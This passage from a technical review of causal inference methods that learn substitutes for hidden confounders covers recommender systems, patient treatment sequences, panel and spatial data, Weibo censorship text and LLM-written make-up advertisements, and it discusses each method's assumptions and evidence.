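where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its distribution function. The second term is the bias. With ρ = 0.8 it is 0.64 for items that half of users rate and 1.65 for items that only 5% rate, so the bias is worst where data are scarcest.

The method estimates ρ and the two functions by maximum likelihood. In data simulated from this model with ρ = 0.6, its mean squared error was 1.5, compared with 3.3 to 3.6 for four standard methods. With no correlation, the standard weighting methods did slightly better. On random items from Coat, the method's best version reached an NDCG of 0.68, compared with 0.67 for the stronger version of Ding and colleagues' bounds and 0.62 for an uncorrected neural recommender. On Yahoo! R3, the NDCGs were 0.71, 0.69 and 0.67. If the errors are not jointly normal, the estimated correlation may partly reflect that incorrect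 assumption.

These scores cannot be compared directly across papers, because researchers prepare the same datasets differently. On Yahoo! R3, plain factorisation has an NDCG between 0.77 and 0.82 in the 2018 paper, 0.56 in the 2023 paper and 0.54 in Li's. Even the ranking of methods can change between papers. Simple weighting beats plain factorisation on both Coat and Yahoo! R3 in Li's experiments, but loses to it on both in the 2023 comparison.

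### A small set of randomised ratings

Randomised ratings can also help to train a recommender. In the horror example, asking 100 random users would give the average rating with a standard error of 0.12, while the average of the 220 ratings from self-selected viewers is off by 1.85. Shuqiang Zhang and colleagues describe an approach that fits models to the chosen and the randomised ratings together and penalises disagreement between them. The randomised part requires no assumption about the confounder. However, users dislike random recommendations, and the resulting samples are usually too small to learn individual tastes.

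How a method uses the randomised ratings also matters. In the 2023 comparison, two weighting methods used some of these ratings to estimate the chances of exposure, and both ranked items slightly worse than plain factorisation on all three datasets.

### Confounding that engineers create

In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) at the advertising company Criteo start instead from the premise that a company knows all the information its system used to choose a recommendation, so in principle no confounder is unobserved. Confounding arises when engineers leave some of that information out of the next model.

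Suppose that half of users are on phones. Advertisement A gets clicks from 6% of phone users and 3% of desktop users, and advertisement B from 7% and 1%. A system that uses the device shows B to 90% of phone users and A to 90% of desktop users. The team then drops the device from the model and retrains it on the existing log. In that log, B has a click rate of 6.4% and A only 3.3%, so the new model shows B to everyone. If each advertisement were shown to all users, A's click rate would be 4.5% and B's 4.0%.

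In Merkov and colleagues' simulation of dropping a feature, the click rate falls for a day and then recovers, because the next model trains on data from a system that no longer uses the feature. An A/B test can make the problem last. If only one version uses the feature and both train on their combined log, the version without it stays confounded for as long as the test runs, which biases the comparison against that version. Training each version on its own log solves the problem but leaves less data for each. The same problem can arise when separate teams build click and sales models with different features.

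This kind of confounding does not require a learned substitute, because the company can adjust for the recorded feature. The deconfounded recommender is for cases where people choose items for reasons that nobody recorded. Merkov and colleagues doubt that work on standard rating datasets carries over easily to commercial systems, which learn mainly from clicks on items they displayed.

None of these studies reports a test on a live system. The evidence for the deconfounded recommender and its rivals comes from stored datasets and simulations, and Merkov and colleagues also used simulated clicks. A live test would randomly assign users to a recommender with or without the substitute and compare what they watch, buy or rate.

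## Substitutes learned from sequences, panels, space and text

Some data record only one treatment at a time, such as the single drug a patient is taking or the level of air pollution in a town. Without many simultaneous causes to learn from, researchers look for evidence about the confounder in earlier treatments, earlier outcomes, neighbouring places or written documents. How well a substitute can work depends largely on whether that evidence is separate from the treatment under study.

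### Several treatments at each step

Wang and Blei advise against using the deconfounder when one cause affects another, which is normal in a sequence of treatments. Bica, Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Time Series Deconfounder*, therefore look for shared confounding among treatments that a patient receives at the same time. Cancer patients, for example, may have chemotherapy, radiotherapy and immunotherapy together, and doctors adjust all three if the tumour becomes resistant to drugs. Resistance also affects survival, but the records may omit it. Resistance changes over time and responds to earlier treatment.

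The factor model makes the k treatments at step t independent given a substitute z_t and the observed covariates x_t:

p(a_t1, …, a_tk | z_t, x_t) = p(a_t1 | z_t, x_t) ⋯ p(a_tk | z_t, x_t)

A recurrent neural network supplies z_t. Such a network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a memory of what it has read. The method works as follows:

1. The recurrent network combines its memory with the previous step's covariates, treatments and substitute to compute z_t.
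2. A separate small network for each treatment predicts that treatment from z_t and x_t.
3. Training adjusts all the networks together until the predictions match the treatments that patients received.
4. An outcome model uses the substitutes alongside the recorded history.

Like the original deconfounder, the method requires that there be no unobserved single-cause confounders, here at any time step. In simulations with 5,000 patients and three treatments, the estimates were almost as accurate as those that used the true confounder. When Bica and colleagues hid a covariate that affected only one treatment, the error was about as large as with no adjustment.

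The network computes z_t from earlier covariates and treatments, which are already in the recorded history, and adds some random noise. z_t therefore contains no new information about the patient and cannot remove confounding that would remain after full adjustment for the history. If a doctor notices a relapse this morning and changes all of today's treatments, z_t cannot reflect the relapse. This limitation does not show up in the simulation because the simulated confounder is a weighted sum of its own past values and past treatments, plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The treatment record almost determines the confounder, so the network helps by summarising a long history well.

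Bica and colleagues also used records of 6,256 intensive-care patients who could receive antibiotics, a ventilator and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Adding the substitutes to a recurrent outcome model cut its prediction error by 10% to 17% for white blood cell count, 6% to 11% for blood pressure and 26% to 33% for oxygen saturation. These errors were measured on outcomes that followed the treatments doctors chose, so, as with self-selected film ratings, better predictions do not show that the method removed confounding.

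### One treatment at each step

The time series deconfounder relies on treatments occurring together, which they cannot do when there is only one treatment at each step. *A Perspective on Individualized Treatment Effects Estimation from Time-series Health Data* (2024) lists this as a limitation. Hatt and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Sequential Deconfounding for Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounders*, use the dependence between steps instead. They assume that the hidden confounder is a fixed trait of the patient, such as housing conditions. They also assume that, given this trait and the current covariates, each treatment may depend on the previous treatment but not on earlier ones.

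Suppose that half of all patients have a hidden trait. Each day, doctors treat patients with the trait with 80% probability and other patients with 20% probability, regardless of earlier treatment. Among patients treated yesterday, those who were also treated the day before have a 76% chance of treatment today, while those who were not have a 50% chance. If treatment can depend directly on only the previous day's treatment, this difference can't arise without a lasting trait, so it is evidence of one. But the same pattern could arise among identical patients if doctors considered the previous two days, for example because they were more willing to continue a drug that a patient had already tolerated twice.

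Hatt and Feuerriegel infer the trait with Gaussian processes, which are flexible models of unknown functions. In their 2021 simulations, the estimates came close to those based on the true confounder. Hiding a covariate that changed over time biased the estimates, but they were still better than unadjusted ones. On records of 3,487 intensive-care patients, the substitute lowered the mean squared error for oxygen saturation after vasopressors from 0.357 to 0.199 with the best outcome model, and for blood pressure from 0.081 to 0.073. These figures again measure only how well the models predict outcomes.

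Hatt and Feuerriegel's identification theorem, in an appendix, is much narrower than the claim of unbiased estimates. It requires the treatment and covariate history to determine the substitute exactly, and it compares only treatment histories that lead to the same substitute. They consider the second condition reasonable because changing a patient's treatment would not change the patient's housing. That is true of housing, but the substitute is a function of the treatments. In the example above, treating a patient every day and never treating the patient lead to very different substitutes, so the theorem does not cover that comparison.

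Exact recovery is also not possible in practice. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) notes that Wang and Blei's theory requires a latent variable with no remaining uncertainty, whereas both sequential methods use approximate inference. A reader would also need reasons to believe that doctors look back only one step and that the trait stays fixed throughout the stay.

### Outcomes recorded before treatment

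A panel records the same units over many periods. Outcomes from before the treatment can act as proxies for a confounder because the treatment cannot have affected them, unless people changed their behaviour in anticipation of it.

A single earlier outcome is seldom enough. In this invented example, a household's electricity use depends on two hidden traits, its basic consumption and its need for heating. The table shows electricity use in kilowatt-hours without treatment.

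| | Mild day | Cool day | Cold day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household A | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Household B | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Household C | 8 | 15 | 22 |

Suppose household C joins a programme to reduce demand just before the cold day and uses 19 units that day. All three households used the same amount on the cool day, so we cannot tell from that day whether A or B is the better comparison. Comparing C with A gives an effect of −1, and comparing it with B gives −6. If we also use the mild day, 60% of A's use plus 40% of B's matches C's on both days. The same mixture predicts 22 units for the cold day, so the effect is −3.

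This is the idea behind synthetic control, which compares a treated unit with a weighted combination of untreated ones. The weights match the hidden traits without anyone estimating them. The underlying model for untreated outcomes is a low-rank factorisation,

Y_it = u_iᵀv_t + ε_it

where u_i holds the traits of unit i, v_t describes the conditions in period t, and ε_it is noise. The periods have to differ in v_t. A year of readings in mild weather would reveal nothing about heating.

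Repeated readings also average out noise, as extra causes do in the deconfounder, provided the noise is independent from one reading to the next. A two-week family holiday, for example, lowers hundreds of half-hourly readings together, so they provide much less information than the same number of readings with independent noise.

*Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* extends the approach to irregular data. Each column of its matrix represents one treatment in one period, and a unit's entry is missing if the unit did not receive that treatment in that period. To fill in a missing entry, the method finds other units with data in that column, then finds columns where both those units and the target unit have data. It learns weights from these shared columns and applies them to the other units' values in the column with the missing entry. An entry can be recoverable even if it had no chance of being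 observed, so the method does not need positivity in the usual sense, but it requires the target's traits to be a weighted combination of the other units' traits. If household C had solar panels and no comparison household did, there might be no suitable weights.

The method also assumes "selection on latent factors", meaning that treatment may depend on the traits but not on the noise. This assumption fails if a household joins the programme because a broken heater caused a huge bill. The household's use would then have fallen even without the programme. The paper calls the assumption fundamentally untestable.

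For household energy data, Ouali, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Twins*, state directly how informative the earlier outcomes must be. If W stands for the hidden confounders and Y_pre for the outcomes before treatment, there must be a function h with

‖W − h(Y_pre)‖ ≤ ε

for some small ε. A neural network compresses each household's earlier consumption and estimates its probability of joining the programme, and the method then finds comparison weights that need not add up to one. Ouali and colleagues name ecological awareness as one possible confounder. To believe the estimates, one has to believe that such awareness already affected consumption before the programme began. If it first matters when the programme starts, earlier meter readings cannot reveal it.

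### Neighbouring places

In spatial data, nearby places often share a confounder. *Spatial Deconfounder* (Khot, Oprescu and colleagues, 2026) divides the United States into grid cells about 25 km wide. In one application, the treatment is whether fine-particle pollution exceeds a guideline, and the outcome is mortality. Humidity may affect both. Pollution in neighbouring cells can also affect a cell's mortality, an effect researchers call interference or spillover.

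Khot and colleagues treat a cell's own pollution and its neighbours' pollution as the multiple causes. A radius of one cell gives nine causes, and a radius of two gives 25. A variational autoencoder infers a substitute z_s for each cell s from these causes and the observed covariates. Its prior favours smooth maps, which amounts to adding a penalty proportional to

Σ (z_s − z_s′)²

where the sum runs over pairs of adjacent cells. A second model predicts the outcome from the treatments, the covariates and the substitute.

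Smoothness is a strong assumption. The penalty blurs a confounder that changes abruptly at a border, such as a state's health policy. Smoothness also separates the confounder from the treatment only if the treatment varies more sharply than the confounder. If humidity and pollution both rose gradually from west to east, a smooth substitute could account for nearly all the variation in pollution and leave little for estimating pollution's effect.

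The theory relies on spatial versions of the deconfounder's assumptions. Confounders that affect only one cell must be in the data, and the local treatments and covariates must determine the substitute exactly. Like Wang and Blei's Theorem 6, the theorem also requires additive effects and a step-function substitute. Khot and colleagues accept that D'Amour's criticism applies in general and claim only that smoothness makes recovery more plausible.

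They tested the method on real maps with simulated outcomes, hiding one important covariate at a time. The next table gives the absolute bias, in standard deviations of the outcome, for the better of two radii for the deconfounder and the better of two spline models. The spline models fit smooth spatial trends and include the neighbours' average treatment. "Local" means that only a cell's own covariates confound its outcome, and "spatial" means that its neighbours' covariates do too.

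| Hidden variable | Deconfounder: direct effect | Deconfounder: spillover | Spline: direct effect | Spline: spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population density, local | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Summer humidity, local | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Ammonium, local | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Population density, spatial | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Organic carbon, spatial | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

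The deconfounder clearly beat several older spatial methods but had little advantage over the splines. Its largest gains, for spillovers in the first two rows, are uncertain because the 95% margin on the spline figures is 0.07. In further tests, its bias grew when the hidden confounders were local to single cells or few cells received the treatment.

Neighbours' pollution would reveal just as much about humidity if it had no effect on the cell's own mortality, although Khot and colleagues describe interference as the source of information about the confounder. It would be more useful without that effect, because any association between neighbours' pollution and the cell's mortality would then have to come from confounding.

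Wu and Franks (2026), in *A Latent Factor Panel Approach to Spatiotemporal Causal Inference*, use measurements of exposure and outcome in many places over time, and assume that a few hidden factors affect both linearly. These assumptions alone give a range of possible effects, much like the ranges that Zheng and colleagues calculate for many causes. To get a single answer, Wu and Franks also assume that the outcome in each place is unaffected by exposure outside a limited neighbourhood. Distant exposures are then negative controls, variables whose association with the outcome can come only from confounding.

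Suppose that there are three places, one hidden factor and no spillovers. We regress the outcome in each place on the exposures in all three. Place 2's exposure has a coefficient of 0.4 for the outcome in place 1 and 0.2 for the outcome in place 3. Place 1's exposure has a coefficient of 0.3 for the outcome in place 3. All three coefficients are pure confounding. With one factor, the table of biases has rank one, so the bias in the coefficient of place 1's exposure for its own outcome must be

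0.4 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.6

If that coefficient is 1.6, the true effect is 1. The method applies matrix completion to the biases and doesn't require the hidden factor to be smooth. In simulations with 50 places, 100 periods and three factors, it was more accurate than adjusting for smooth functions of location.

Wu and Franks then studied how fine-particle pollution affects birth weight, using data from 1,209 Californian ZIP codes for 2018 to 2024. They estimated that an increase of 10 micrograms per cubic metre lowered average birth weight by 14.9 g, with a 95% interval from 5.6 to 24.3 g. Earlier meta-analyses had estimated reductions of 17 to 28 g. Here the factors describe correlation across the seven years, so pollution in other years has the same role as the distant exposures. With seven years of data, the model can include at most three factors.

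When Wu and Franks left out groups of covariates, their estimates changed less than those of two other methods. This supports the adjustment, though they acknowledge that the remaining changes show the factor assumption does not hold exactly. The adjustment also depends on the assumption that pollution does not affect later confounders, for example by causing wealthier families to move away.

### Confounders contained in a document

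Text poses an easier problem when a person could identify the confounder by reading it. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, study whether having a post censored on the Chinese platform Weibo affects what the user does next. Censors choose posts for their content, and people who write about sensitive subjects may behave differently even without censorship. The content is therefore a confounder, but the researcher has the full text and could in principle read every post and record its subject and tone.

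The method replaces that reader with a language model:

1. An open-source model reproduces each post, and the researcher saves the internal representation R, a list of numbers from which the model generates the text.
2. A neural network compresses R into a shorter summary f(R) that predicts the outcome for both censored and uncensored posts.
3. A second network estimates the probability of censorship from f(R) and the other recorded confounders.
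4. A doubly robust estimator combines the two networks' predictions.

In the model, R fully determines the text, so R must contain every feature of the text. Imai and Nakamura call f(R) a "deconfounder", but it has little in common with Wang and Blei's procedure. Their method does not require inferring a missing variable from patterns among the treatments, so D'Amour's impossibility theorem does not apply to f(R).

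Overlap remains a difficulty because whether censors removed a post may be almost perfectly predictable from its full text, which leaves no similar censored and uncensored posts to compare. The summary helps by discarding features that predict censorship but not the outcome. It cannot help if censors remove every post on some subject and that subject also predicts later behaviour.

An earlier study matched posts by topic, which left 879 of the 75,324 posts. Imai and Nakamura used all the posts and found that censorship reduced later posting, which the matching study had not found, and raised the rate of future censorship more than that study had estimated. They also checked how much each estimate changed after adding a count of 60 censorship-related keywords, since an estimate should change little if the method has already captured the posts' content.

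| Outcome | Their method, all posts | Their method, matched posts | Topic matching, matched posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of later posts | 8% | 24% | 535% |
| Share censored | 0.7% | 20% | 20% |
| Share missing | 4% | 28% | 63% |

Much of the improvement comes from the larger sample. On the matched posts, the two methods were equally stable for the share censored. The 535% figure has a very large standard error.

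The estimated effects also depend on the choice of representation. Qwen3, a ready-made text representation, gave broadly similar effects, but an older one called Sentence-BERT suggested that censorship lowers the rate of future censorship. The theory guarantees that R contains the confounder, but not that a network trained on a finite sample will extract it. No representation of the post can capture something outside it, such as a user's offline activism. Imai and Nakamura adjust for the date and the user's earlier censorship, so their result is credible only if these and the text cover all the important confounders.

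### Marketing labels and generated advertisements

*Causal Value Attribution of Marketing Labels in LLM-Generated Ads* (You, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) applies similar tools to a harder problem, using 29,177 advertisements for foundation make-up. For each advertisement, marketers chose an average of about 11 labels from a list of 72, such as "oil control" or "cost-effective", and a language model wrote the text from them. The outcome is the number of likes, comments and saves. Campaign budgets and passing trends may affect both the labels and the response, and they need not appear in the text.

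The order of events also differs from the Weibo study, where the post exists before the censor acts. Here, the labels come before the advertisement's text. Readers never see the labels, so adjusting for the whole text would remove the effect that You and colleagues want to measure. Their outcome equation therefore includes only the part of the text that the labels do not predict, although in their theorem on removing confounding they adjust for the full representation.

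For confounders outside the text, they use the original deconfounder to infer 12 shared factors from how labels occur together. The factor model has a predictive score of 0.72, well above Wang and Blei's threshold of 0.1, but passing the threshold does not show that the factors remove confounding. Labels may also occur together because their meanings are related. For example, a product for oily skin will tend to have both "oil control" and "oily skin". Another part of the model lets labels influence one another, which conflicts with the deconfounder's assumption that causes do not influence one another.

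You and colleagues do not assume that single-label confounders are absent. They try to limit the damage with a bound on the total error of the form

A₀ (1 + √(M/n + M/K))

where M is the number of factors, n the number of advertisements and K the number of labels. The bound never falls below A₀, however large the dataset. With a constant calibrated from the data, it comes to 0.243, three times the average estimated effect of 0.081. A separate sensitivity analysis puts the relative bias at only 0.07%, but it estimates the influence of single-label confounders from that of the shared factors, and nothing in the label data can confirm that link.

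The study has stronger evidence from a controlled field experiment, which the recommender studies lacked. Label combinations that the model recommended received 32.7% more engagement than the control combinations (p = 0.0053) and did about as well as combinations chosen by human experts. This result supports the recommended combinations as a whole, but it is weaker evidence for the estimated effects of single labels, because a model that merely predicted engagement well might also have recommended successful combinations.
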